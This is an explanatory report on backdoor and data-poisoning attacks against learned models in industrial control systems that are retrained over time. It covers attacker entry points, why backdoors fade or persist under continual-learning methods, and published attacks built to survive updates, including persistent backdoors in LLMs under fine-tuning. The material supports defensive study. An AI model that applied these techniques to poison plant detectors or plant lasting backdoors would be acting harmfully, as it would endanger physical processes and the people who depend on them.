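# Backdoor attacks on industrial IoT systems that keep learning after deployment

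## Industrial systems that keep learning, and how a backdoor gets in

The industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) consists of the networked sensors, controllers and computers that monitor or run industrial equipment. A waterworks or chemical plant equipped this way is a cyber-physical system, one in which computers sense and control a physical process. Many such plants use machine-learning models to spot faults, plan maintenance or predict the quality of a batch. Because the plant changes, a model that fitted it well last year may fit it badly now, so operators retrain the model on newer data.

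An attacker who can slip false examples into the new data used for retraining, or tamper with the training software, may be able to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern in the input or an operating condition of the plant. Without the trigger, the model works as its owners expect. A backdoor remains in a model that is trained once and then fixed, but if the model keeps training, later updates may erase the backdoor, preserve it or carry it to other devices.

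### From the sensor to the cloud

For example, a water tank four metres deep might have a level sensor, an inlet pump and an outlet valve. The sensor measures 2.4 metres and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a specialized computer that runs the tank's control loop in real time. The PLC starts the pump when the level drops below 1.5 metres and stops it at 3 metres. It also forwards the reading to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Engineers use this system to program and oversee the PLCs, operators watch the tank on a display, and a database called the historian stores every reading and pump state.

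Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, describe this layout as two network segments. Sensors, pumps and PLCs form a remote segment, often spread over a large area. The SCADA computer, the display and the historian form a separate control segment. Many IIoT designs also send data through an edge gateway and then to cloud servers. The gateway is a small computer near the equipment that gathers data from many devices and may train a model locally. The cloud servers, run by the company or a vendor, can combine data from several sites.

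Learned models can appear at almost every level of an industrial system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts them by level. Field devices such as the tank sensor supply the data. Some modern PLCs and edge controllers run lightweight models for tasks like local anomaly detection. Higher up, some models search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and others use the historian's records to predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models are mostly used in the business network at the top.

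Suppose the tank has a learned anomaly detector in the control segment, where such detectors typically sit. Kravchik and colleagues worked with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The network is trained on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal sequences of levels and pump states well and unusual ones poorly. The detector measures the gap between the real and rebuilt values and raises an alarm when the gap stays above a threshold for a window of consecutive readings, so a single electrical spike does not trigger it.

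An attacker could make the sensor report a nearly empty tank when the tank is full. The PLC then keeps pumping and the tank overflows. A detector without a backdoor should catch this. With the pump on and the outlet shut, it might predict a level of 3.6 metres from the pattern it has learned. If the sensor reports 0.5 metres, the gap is 3.1 metres, well above a threshold of, say, 0.3 metres.

The detector is vulnerable when it is retrained. The PLC and the detector receive the same false value, and the historian stores it with the genuine ones. If the next round of training uses the historian's data, the detector learns to treat as normal any false values the attacker inserted without setting off an alarm.

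### Why operators retrain, and how often

CISA's guidance lists model drift among the main risks of AI in plants and notes that changes to a production process can be enough to cause it. Sensors lose calibration as they age, pumps wear, a firmware update changes how a device reports its values, and demand for water rises in summer. A factory may also introduce a product that was not in the model's training data. Such changes are usually called concept drift, which means a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between the data and the right answer. Some researchers use the term only for a change in that relation and call a change in the inputs data drift.

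Kravchik and colleagues cite a test on two public datasets that researchers collected from the same testbed at different times. The data had drifted enough between the two to make a detector trained on the older set useless. They also mention a model that predicts the flow of material in an industrial boiler. The boiler's operators retrain the model because the fuel feed is never quite standard.

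In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), all employees of the chemical maker Merck Group, studied about 1,200 batches of a product for chip factories, made over five years at three or four batches a week. Their model predicted the quality of a batch from its raw materials using a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The data shifted abruptly when a supplier moved production to another site, and slowly because of worn equipment, temperature, humidity and ageing materials.

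The team replayed this history under different retraining schedules. With no retraining, many errors were larger than the full width of the plant's tolerance range for the finished product. Retraining every 100 batches helped only a little. Retraining every five batches cut out-of-range predictions by about 80 percent in the cases the paper plots. In the paper's wider benchmark, the same schedule reduced large errors by less, roughly 25 to 30 percent after the sudden shift and 10 to 15 percent under gradual drift. More frequent retraining generally did better, and the team recommends retraining on a fixed schedule, about every five batches.

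The Merck team considered retraining when a drift alarm goes off, but rejected it. Setting a reliable alarm threshold is hard when a plant makes fewer than ten batches a week and real shifts are difficult to distinguish from ordinary noise. An alarm that depends on bad predictions also comes only after those predictions have been made. A schedule lets the plant plan its computing and maintenance windows. It also creates a security risk, which the Merck team had no reason to discuss because their subject was accuracy. An intruder can learn the schedule, and Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows when a detector retrains can time the false data to match, while one who does not know must inject it several times.

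### Three ways for an update to arrive

In scheduled retraining, someone collects recent data in one place, trains a new version of the model and installs it. In on-device learning, the device that uses the model also trains it, without contacting a server. In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to many devices or sites. Each trains the model on its own raw readings, which stay on site, and sends back an update. The server combines these updates into the next shared version.

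Of the three, scheduled retraining has the strongest evidence. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes production teams in general as often relying on fixed schedules or fixed drift thresholds. The Merck study, conducted inside a manufacturer, arrives at the same practice, but it offers only an offline benchmark and a recommendation for one product. People usually remain involved. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) cites interviews in which practitioners described monitoring their models, calling in a human when something looked wrong and reverting bad deployments. These sources don't measure what share of factories follow these practices.

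There is less evidence of on-device learning in working plants than research papers on IIoT security tend to imply. CISA's examples of AI in PLCs and edge controllers are models that are already trained when they arrive, and the controller only runs them. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (Tim and Kuniyilh, 2026) likewise limits the devices to data collection and light inference, and places the updates at the edge or in the cloud, depending on the resources available. For the tank, a reasonable guess is a frozen detector near the PLC and a training job on a gateway or server.

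Researchers have proposed many federated learning systems. *FedTR* (2024), for example, is a research framework that would let several manufacturing plants train a shared model for visual inspection, each on its own images, because any single plant has too few. Running such a system across organizations takes a rare mix of skills, according to people interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), and developers struggle to find faults on client systems that they have little permission to access. Even in health care, where privacy law gives a strong reason to keep data local, a review cited in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) found that only ten of 107 studies reported deployment in real clinical settings. Factories may differ, but a published federated attack on industrial data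 does not show that many plants are exposed to it today.

### Continual learning in outline

Retraining can mean discarding the old model. The fixed-window version of the Merck schedule fits a new model to the latest 100 batches each time and ignores all older ones. Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, instead trains one model on a sequence of data or tasks while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning when it trains on new data. For example, a tank detector that adapts to summer demand may no longer recognize normal January demand.

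When a plant builds each model afresh, a false example can affect the model only while it remains in the training data. With a window of 100 batches and retraining every five batches, one tampered batch is used in 20 successive trainings and drops out after six to eight months at the Merck plant's rate of production. If the window keeps growing instead, the batch never leaves. In a continually trained network, the example's effect can also persist in the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, which pass from each version to the next even after the data has gone.

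Researchers distinguish several settings by what changes between updates. In domain-incremental learning, conditions change but the possible answers don't, so a detector still sorts readings into normal and abnormal after the sensor has aged or the season has changed. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows, as when engineers train a fault classifier that already recognizes leaks and stuck valves to recognize a failing pump bearing as well. Tim and Kuniyilh add stream-incremental learning, in which data arrives continuously with no marked boundaries between tasks. This is probably closest to the tank's situation, since nothing marks when a sensor starts to drift. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices*, also describe an easier setting in which the model is always given the identity of the task, as it would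 be on a production line that tags its data with a recipe number.

Methods against forgetting fall into three broad families, including regularization and replay. Regularization penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, so new training mostly changes the others. Replay keeps a small store of old samples, called the replay buffer, and mixes them into each new round of training. Tim and Kuniyilh describe replay as especially common in IoT research, with the buffer stored on an edge device or gateway.

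The remaining family reuses learned representations. Engineers freeze the model's early layers, which turn raw readings into useful features, and train only small added parts for each new task. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) lists this family beside the other two. Li and colleagues have a related but broader category, parameter isolation, which reserves separate parameters for each task whether or not the tasks share a frozen base.

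Each family protects what a model has already learned without checking whether an attacker tampered with it. Salish and Kuniyilh argue that all three can therefore preserve a backdoor, although the attack they tested involved only a regularization method and used network traffic rather than readings from a plant.

### What counts as a backdoor

Write f for the trained model, x for an ordinary input and y for the correct answer. Let δ be the trigger and y* the answer the attacker wants. Salish and Kuniyilh define a backdoored model by two conditions that hold together:

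f(x) = y  and  f(x ⊕ δ) = y*

The symbol ⊕ means applying the trigger to the input. The trigger might be a sticker in one corner of a photograph, or, in sensor data, a slight ripple on the signal or a rare combination of operating conditions.

In the tank, let x be a minute of readings from the overflow attack, with the sensor reporting 0.5 metres while the pump runs and the outlet stays shut. The correct output y is "abnormal", and a backdoored detector still produces it for x alone. When the attacker adds the ripple δ to x, the detector outputs "normal", which is y*. Without the ripple, it still classifies normal readings as normal and raises an alarm for unrelated faults, so an engineer who tests it on ordinary data finds nothing wrong.

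The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If 92 of 100 triggered overflow attacks pass as normal, the rate is 92 percent. When a model keeps learning, the rate can change with each update, so reports should state when it was measured. A backdoor that scores 92 percent on the day it is planted and 15 percent after ten clean updates has low persistence, and is little use to an attacker who planned to wait a year.

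Backdoors are easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and looks for an input that an honestly trained model already gets wrong. For the tank, the attacker would have to find false levels that cause an overflow but look normal to the detector. Kravchik and colleagues note that earlier work had found this very hard for an attacker who controls only some of the sensors, because the false values must agree with everything else the detector receives. A backdoor removes much of that difficulty in advance by changing the detector. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor, but the new model may well still be vulnerable to evasion.

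Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns, and planting a backdoor is one use of it. Cruder poisoning makes the model worse overall. If someone feeds the tank detector random levels until it misses half of all faults and raises false alarms every hour, f(x) = y fails on ordinary inputs and the operators will notice.

The attack that Kravchik and colleagues built falls between the two. It trains the detector to accept one specific false sequence, while normal operation still raises no alarms. The attack needs no separate trigger because the detector accepts the false sequence itself. This report calls the gradual version slow poisoning and treats it separately from backdoors in the strict sense.

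### Where an attacker can get in

The sensor is the most basic entry point. In the threat model of Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker replaces or reprograms a sensor, influences it from outside, or sends false data to the PLC over the cable or radio link. The PLC may be locked away, but sensors spread across a large site often are not. Spare sensors offer limited protection because plants install them against random faults, and an attacker who can reach one sensor can often reach its spare, which is in the same place and commonly comes from the same supplier. This attacker cannot alter data on the link between the PLC and the supervisory system, so the controller and the detector always receive the same false data.

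Researchers assume that even this modest attacker has considerable knowledge or access. Kravchik and colleagues assume full knowledge of the detector, including its parameters and retraining frequency, reasoning that state-sponsored groups commonly attack such systems. Salish and Kuniyilh's attacker starts with a few compromised devices but can also monitor the loss on each training sample (the error that training tries to reduce), and their method relies on how the model's parameters change during training. Tampering with a level sensor would reveal neither the loss nor the parameters, so their attacker has in effect reached the training server as well.

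Intruders reach industrial controllers, and one who can write to a PLC's memory may be able to falsify readings before the historian stores them. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency and four other federal bodies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were searching the internet for exposed Siemens controllers. The attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, that can read and write a PLC's memory and control programs. Water and wastewater was among the most targeted sectors. The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and their advisory does not report that anyone poisoned a learned model. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) also mentions reports from earlier that month of suspected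 Iranian state-backed hackers targeting water systems in several US states.

A single intrusion can have a greater effect when it happens further from the industrial process. A gateway that holds a replay buffer is an attractive target because the training software reuses the same stored samples at every update, so a false sample placed there once keeps influencing the model. In federated learning, a malicious participant can send a doctored update directly to the server. The damage depends on how the server combines updates.

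Other routes begin outside the plant. A vendor may deliver a pretrained model that was backdoored during its original training, or an intruder may alter the code that collects data, trains the model and installs the result. CISA advises operators to ask vendors where their models come from and who hosts them, and to demand a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. It also recommends pushing data out of the plant network without giving outside systems persistent access to it. This makes the PLC harder to reach from the cloud, but it doesn't stop false readings from being sent out along with true ones.

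| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can alter | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Physical or network access to a field device or its link to the PLC | Readings that go to the controller, the detector and the historian | Data already in storage; answers that engineers or laboratories assign |
| Replay buffer or gateway | Write access to the gateway or its storage | Old samples that return in later updates; training done on the gateway | Readings before they arrive at the gateway; models trained elsewhere |
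| Federated client | Control of one participating device or site | That client's data and the update it sends | Other clients' data; the server's method of combining updates |
| Pretrained model | A place in the supply chain, or influence over the original training data | Features and behaviour present before installation | The data the plant later uses for its own training |
| Training code | Write access to the software that trains or installs models | Data selection, answers, training objective and finished parameters | The physical process and the original sensor signals |

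After planting a backdoor, an attacker must still get the trigger into the model's input when they want the backdoor to activate. An attacker who controls the tank's level sensor can use it for both steps. Someone who corrupted a vendor's model two years earlier may never have had access to the plant, and so needs either a second way in or a trigger that the plant will produce by itself, such as a rare operating condition. Relying on the plant to produce the trigger leaves the attacker little control over when the backdoor activates.

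## Why later training erases some backdoors and keeps others

An attacker may plant a backdoor months before using it, and the operator will probably update the model several times in between. Those updates alone can undo much of the attack. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three ordinary backdoors in an image classifier and then trained it on further, clean tasks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. One attack adds a fixed patch to the picture, another varies the patch from picture to picture, and the third adds a pattern too faint to notice and leaves the training labels correct. After the first task, the classifier labelled a picture of a dog containing the trigger as a cat. Two or three tasks later, it labelled the picture correctly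 under all three attacks.

That demonstration follows a single picture. In the paper's fuller comparison, which used the same network and learning method, the three attacks averaged success rates of 73 to 75 percent over the five tasks, although the rates declined markedly. For example, a rate that falls in equal steps from 100 to 50 percent averages 75, so these backdoors probably faded without disappearing. The averages don't fully support the paper's conclusion that existing attacks are "ineffective" in continual learning.

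### What clean updates do to a backdoor

The simplest kind of update is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on new data without specifically protecting what it learned before. Clean data contains no triggered examples paired with the attacker's answer, so the new training does not reinforce the backdoor. Fitting the new data also changes some of the parameters the backdoor depends on, which can weaken it. In federated training, updates from honest clients have a similar effect.

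In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) measured how fast clean updates erase backdoors in models trained on photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST). To imitate drift, they rotated the digits by another four degrees before each update and shifted the colours of the photographs. Without updates, the digit model's accuracy would have fallen from 99 to 46 percent over 15 rounds, but regular fine-tuning kept it accurate. The team poisoned the training data once, usually 10 percent of it, and counted the clean updates during which the attack success rate stayed above 50 percent. All three backdoors decayed on both datasets.

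Backdoors faded faster with larger drift between updates and with a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. At the highest rate, no backdoor stayed above 50 percent through even one update, but the digit model's accuracy fell to 91 percent and the photograph model's fell from 92 to 60. Raising the rate briefly and then lowering it removed backdoors nearly as well without the loss of accuracy. Backdoors from the model's first full training usually outlasted those that entered in a later update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones.

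If the same holds for plant data, a backdoor in a vendor's original model will tend to outlast one that enters through a tampered sensor during a routine update. Either kind will also fade slowly in a plant whose conditions barely change. But rotated digits are a crude substitute for data from an ageing level sensor, and the experiment assumes that the attacker poisons the data only once.

The team also proved that clean fine-tuning eventually removes the backdoor when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. For example, in a model with one parameter, suppose clean data alone would put the lowest point at 0 and poisoned data alone would put it at 1. If the two bowls are equally steep and 10 percent of the samples are poisoned, training on the mixture settles at 0.1. Clean fine-tuning then moves the parameter back towards 0. If each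 step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, 35 percent of the original displacement is left after ten steps and about 10 percent after 22. If each step closes half the remaining distance, 6 percent is left after four steps.

In the proof, recovery takes longer with more poison. In the neural networks, however, a larger share of poison made the backdoors last longer only up to a point. Beyond that point they became shorter-lived, and at the highest shares the first update removed them. The proof also assumes that the fine-tuning data has not drifted from the original distribution. A neural network's loss has many low points, so a network can fit the clean data well and still keep the backdoor.

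### How penalties on change protect it

Continual-learning methods interfere with this erosion on purpose, because the same process destroys useful learning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used regularization method, adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is one of the model's parameters, θ*_i is its value after the previous task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the parameter's Fisher importance, which measures how sensitive the model's performance on the old data is to that parameter. The training software estimates F_i by squaring the derivative of the old loss with respect to θ_i for each old sample and averaging the results.

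Suppose a parameter ended the old task at 0 and would fit the new data best at 1. Let the new loss have a curvature of 1, so that L_new = ½(θ − 1)², and let λF = 9. The total is lowest where (θ − 1) + 9θ = 0, or θ = 0.1, so the parameter moves only a tenth of the way to its new optimum. The penalty protects the old value equally whether that value helps the tank's detector recognize a leak or helps it ignore an overflow attack.

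The penalty slows erosion but doesn't stop it. If every update starts from the latest value and pulls towards the same optimum with the same strength, the remaining distance to that optimum shrinks by a tenth each time, leaving 35 percent of it after ten updates.

A rare backdoor may also get much less protection than the example suggests. Suppose only poisoned samples use a certain parameter, and they make up 1 percent of the old data. F is averaged over all samples, so it is a hundredth of what it would be if every sample used the parameter in the same way. λF drops from 9 to 0.09, and a new task with curvature 1 moves the parameter 92 percent of the way.

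Training on clean data may also barely change a parameter that matters only when the trigger is present. If the new loss has a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, the parameter again moves only a tenth of the way. In this toy example, a backdoor can last in parameters that the model also needs for its ordinary task, because the penalty limits changes to them, or in parameters that ordinary data barely affects.

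Synaptic Intelligence (SI) uses the same form of penalty but builds up its importance scores while training is under way. At each step, it credits a parameter with the drop in loss that the parameter's own movement produced. At the end of the task, it divides the total credit w_i by the square of the distance d_i between the parameter's starting and final values:

Ω_i = w_i / (d_i² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. SI adds up these scores over the tasks and uses them where EWC uses F. A parameter that moved by 2 and lowered the loss by 8 gets a score of about 2, while one that moved just as far but lowered the loss by 0.08 gets about 0.02. The score includes any drop in loss that came from fitting poisoned samples. Salish and Kuniyilh's attack on IoT network traffic targets a learner that uses SI. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization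 and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, note that EWC and SI rest on the same principle and differ mainly in how they compute importance.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the method in the dog experiment, works differently, although Guo and colleagues also class it as regularization. It records the old model's outputs on the new task's inputs and trains the updated model to keep producing similar outputs. Clean inputs carry no trigger, so the recorded outputs reflect little or none of the backdoor. This may be one reason the ordinary attacks faded, though Guo and colleagues attribute the fading to large changes in the parameters.

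They measured those changes for six learning methods, using a small network that learned handwritten digits two at a time. On their scale, the average change was 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM, a replay method. The four methods they class as regularization averaged 5.46, and the two replay methods averaged 9.21. Other things being equal, smaller changes should leave more of a backdoor in place. But a backdoor may depend on a small share of the parameters, and an average over the whole network doesn't show whether those parameters changed.

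### What stays in a replay buffer

Replay preserves old examples instead of old parameter values, so whether a backdoor survives depends partly on whether poisoned samples remain in the buffer. Suppose a gateway has received 2,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, and keeps a buffer of 500 drawn uniformly at random from everything it has seen. About 25 samples in the buffer will be poisoned. If all later data is clean, new samples gradually replace them. After 100,000 samples, the expected number of poisoned samples in the buffer is 500 × 100 / 100,000, or 0.5, and there is a 61 percent chance that none remains.

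An engineer might instead reserve equal space in the buffer for each class, so that examples of rare faults are not lost. With ten classes, each gets 50 places. If the attacker's 100 samples are labeled as a rare fault that has 100 genuine examples, and no more examples of that fault arrive, about 25 of its 50 places will hold poisoned samples and will continue to hold them.

| Samples seen so far | Poisoned samples expected in the evenly sampled buffer | Chance that the evenly sampled buffer holds none | Poisoned samples expected in the class-balanced buffer |
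|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25 | Almost zero | 25 |
| 10,000 | 5 | Under 1 percent | 25 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 61 percent | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95 percent | 25 |

Once the gateway has received 100,000 samples, poisoned samples make up 0.1 percent of the stream but 5 percent of the class-balanced buffer. If each training step draws 32 samples from that buffer, it will include 1.6 poisoned ones on average, which reinforce the backdoor.

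Whether a backdoor lasts depends heavily on the label the attacker needs. An attacker who wants to hide an overflow from a detector that sorts readings into normal and abnormal must label the poisoned samples "normal". That is usually the most common class, so new normal samples will replace the poisoned ones even in a class-balanced buffer. A backdoor that makes a fault classifier mistake a leak for a rare bearing failure is more likely to last, because few new samples of that class arrive to replace the poisoned ones. The same is true of a backdoor that hides overflows in a plant that reserves buffer space by recipe, if the poisoned samples belong to a recipe the plant seldom runs.

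A-GEM also uses its buffer to limit updates. When a training step would raise the average loss on a selection of stored samples, A-GEM changes the step's direction. If enough of those samples are poisoned, a step that unlearns the backdoor will raise that loss, and A-GEM will partly cancel the step.

Other replay methods store no real samples. Instead, they train a second network to imitate old data and mix its output into the new training data. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested one such method, deep generative replay (DGR), on digits that arrived in pairs. They poisoned only the first task, which contained 0s and 1s. When the model trained on its third task, the trigger appeared in the generated 0s and 1s, and also in generated 2s and 3s from the clean second task. In the version of DGR that Umer and Polikar described in 2021, the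 previous model also labels the generated samples. A backdoored model would label the triggered samples as the attacker intended, so each update could renew the backdoor even with no poisoned samples in storage.

Regular replay of clean old data can also work against an attacker. Umer and Polikar describe it as a natural defence because it keeps retraining the model on the correct answers. Their attack gets around this by adding the trigger and a false label to examples from the old task, then inserting them into the training data for later tasks.

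### Spread to tasks the attacker never poisoned

Early work on backdoors in continual learning focused more on whether a backdoor can damage what a model learned earlier than on how long the backdoor lasts. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a network with EWC on five digit tasks. They left the first task clean and poisoned 1 percent of the training data in each of the other four, with a small grey square as the trigger. The network still classified clean images from the first task as well as before, but when half of that task's test images carried the square, accuracy fell from 97.8 to 68.6 percent. Umer et al. compare this to a false memory in a person, because the misinformation comes after the learning it distorts.

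Those figures imply that the network misclassified about 60 percent of the images with the square. When the team poisoned only the last of the five tasks, accuracy fell to 91.4 percent, which implies that it misclassified about 15 percent of them. Poisoning repeatedly thus did much more damage than poisoning once on this dataset, where each task scrambles the digits' pixels differently. On a second dataset, which splits the digits into pairs, poisoning the last task alone did about as much damage as poisoning four tasks.

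Umer and colleagues argue that EWC will retain the misinformation just as it retains anything else. Their experiments don't test this, because in every scenario the attacker poisons the final task, so no clean update follows that could erase the backdoor. The 2021 paper extended the attack to SI and generative replay. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) added harder image datasets and limited the attacker to poisoning one task, with a trigger too faint for people to see.

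Zhong and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives later training by poisoning the first of ten digit tasks and leaving the other nine clean, using 11 learning methods. For most methods, the trigger still caused large losses of accuracy on later tasks. The main exception was XdG, which gives each task its own largely separate set of neurons, the small computing units of the network. With EWC, poisoning 0.1 percent of the first task's data cut average accuracy on triggered images to 14.5 percent, about 80 points below normal. The trigger affected later tasks more than earlier ones. Under DGR, poisoning the first task brought accuracy on triggered images from all later tasks close to zero, while poisoning the last task lowered accuracy on earlier ones by only about 30 percent.

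These numbers don't necessarily contradict the fading that Guo and colleagues found, because the two papers measure different things. Zhong and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, which is an easier goal than one chosen answer. Their digit tasks are also easy enough for continual-learning methods to retain well. The backdoor spread less on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, where the methods forget much of their ordinary learning. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models were forgetting the backdoor along with everything else, and expect better continual-learning methods to be more vulnerable on such data.

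### Attacks designed to outlast updates

An attacker who knows that the model will change can plan for it, as Guo and colleagues did in designing two attacks. In the first, the blind task backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss, without needing to see the training data. The altered code adds triggered examples during training and limits the harm to earlier tasks. Because this code runs at every update, it plants the backdoor again each time. The attack's high success rates show what compromised training software can do, but they don't measure whether the backdoor would survive updates made without the attacker's code.

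The second attack, the latent task backdoor, is a real test of persistence because the attacker controls the training of only one task, as the publisher of a pretrained model would, and all other training is clean. The attacker ties the trigger to the neurons that matter most to that task's ordinary answers, expecting later training to change them little. The attacker measures importance with the same Fisher quantity that EWC uses.

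The team checked this expectation with ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, which learned five CIFAR-10 tasks using A-GEM. They compared 200 neurons that were important to the first task with 200 chosen at random. Over the later tasks, the important neurons' connection weights changed by 0.05 on average and the random neurons' by 0.36. An appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what seems to be the same comparison, so the gap may be threefold instead of sevenfold. The tasks also relied on mostly different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4 percent between any two. The best evidence comes from a control experiment, in which the attack began to fail at the second task when its trigger was tied to random neurons but kept working through all five when it was tied to important ones.

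Where the attacker puts the backdoor seems to matter more than how much the network changes overall. The main test of the latent attack covered six learning methods, three small image datasets and two networks, with a fixed patch as the trigger. Average success rates were around 90 percent, and the lowest was 82 percent, for ResNet18 with XdG on CIFAR-10. An orange ball in ordinary photographs also worked as a trigger, with success rates of 86 percent under LwF and 82 percent under DGR. LwF and EWC are among the methods that change parameters less, yet the attack worked about equally well against the replay methods after the team adapted it to use more neurons.

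The 91 percent success rate against DGR on one of the digit datasets has little practical significance, because DGR classified only 22 to 37 percent of the images there correctly even without an attack. The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy by about four or five percentage points in most of the averages. Guo and colleagues call this drop minimal, but an engineer who compares each model with the previous one might notice it.

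A more serious limit is that all the tests used task-based learning, in which the model knows the task and chooses only among that task's answers. In class-incremental learning, the model chooses among all the answers it has learned so far. The latent attack depends on the neurons important to a task staying stable, but *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), finds that they do not stay stable in this setting. This is probably because the network must lower the scores of old classes on the new inputs to learn a new class, which changes neurons that task-based training could leave alone.

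The ICML paper finds that the backdoors that last are in the network's shallow layers, those closest to the input. Its attack, PBTO, trains a substitute model on similar tasks, records how the parameters change, and tunes a single trigger to work at every stage and rely on the shallow layers. After the last task, PBTO's success rate was still high on all of the paper's benchmarks, while the rates of representative earlier attacks had dropped substantially.

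This appears to conflict with a measurement by Guo and colleagues, who found that the earlier layers changed more than the last one in five of their six methods. However, they used a small network of three fully connected layers and measured how far its parameters moved. The ICML paper concerns function, and a layer's parameters can shift considerably while the features it extracts remain useful. The question matters for plants that freeze the early layers and train only small added parts. If a vendor's frozen layers contain a backdoor, later updates cannot erase it there, although changes in the upper layers may still alter what the trigger does.

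*Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) studies learners with a similar design. A large pretrained image model stays fixed while the system learns a pool of prompts, which are small sets of numbers that steer the model. For each image, the system usually picks the few best-matching prompts. The attacker supplies the pictures for one class, doesn't know the model and can't change any labels. The attacker tunes the trigger on a substitute learner that keeps training, so the trigger must keep working as the prompts change. When the trigger appears in an image, the system picks prompts that lead to the attacker's class.

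With 25 poisoned pictures, 0.1 percent of the data, the adapted attack succeeded at least 93 percent of the time in 17 of 18 combinations of learner and task sequence. The exception was CODA-Prompt over twenty tasks, where the success rate was 71 percent, compared with 98 percent over five tasks and 97 percent over ten. CODA-Prompt blends all its prompts instead of picking a few, so clean prompts keep some influence. All six learners had their lowest rates on the longest sequence, but the other five lost less than five percentage points between the shortest sequence and the longest. On a set of bird photographs, an ordinary attack succeeded only 10 to 58 percent of the time over five tasks, while the adapted attack succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time.

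Nguyen and colleagues also tested pictures containing the trigger on learners that nobody had poisoned, a check that any claim of persistence should include. When they tuned the trigger with a standard loss function, it fooled these clean learners in 34 to 97 percent of cases. Such a trigger is at least partly an evasion attack, and it can appear to survive any number of updates because it depends little on a backdoor that training could erase. With a different loss function, the rate on clean learners was zero. The same check matters for PBTO, whose attackers also optimize the trigger across many states of a model.

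Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to large language models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They designed poisoned examples that push the model's weights in a similar direction to clean tasks, so later clean training is less likely to suppress the backdoor. They report more than 99 percent persistence in the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 model families after a series of fine-tuning tasks.

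### When continual learning amplifies a backdoor

Continual learning usually does not amplify a backdoor compared with leaving the model frozen, which preserves the backdoor at full strength indefinitely. In these experiments, clean updates mostly left the attack's success rate level or lowered it, and even the latent attack weakened slightly with each task on average. Continual learning does amplify the backdoor compared with training a new model only on clean data, because the new model starts without one.

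A continual-learning method probably preserves a backdoor better than plain fine-tuning does when it protects something the backdoor depends on, such as a neuron that ordinary work also needs or a poisoned sample in a buffer. This is doubtful when the protection misses the backdoor, as it seems to under LwF, or when an evenly sampled buffer dilutes the poison. The evidence is indirect because neither the six methods in Guo and colleagues' study nor the 11 in Zhong and colleagues' include plain fine-tuning. The drop in spread from digits to CIFAR, where the learners forgot more, fits the claim, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

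Continual learning also gives an attacker more chances to plant a backdoor. Zhong and colleagues calculate that someone with a 30 percent chance of poisoning any one task has a 97 percent chance of poisoning at least one of ten tasks. The calculation treats the attempts as independent and assumes that no failed attempt alerts the defenders. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that backdoors survived longer when the poisoning continued through later updates. An attacker who still controls the tank's level sensor therefore has little need for a backdoor that lasts for years, because they can try to plant it again at each retraining.

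## Backdoor experiments on sensor data and industrial tasks

Almost all the persistence experiments described so far used photographs or handwritten digits. A plant's models receive levels, pressures, currents and vibrations, and a trigger in such data has to look like readings the equipment could produce. Researchers have planted working backdoors in forecasting and fault-detection models for sensor data. Most of those models stayed fixed after training, so the experiments are better evidence of whether a backdoor can be planted than of how long it lasts.

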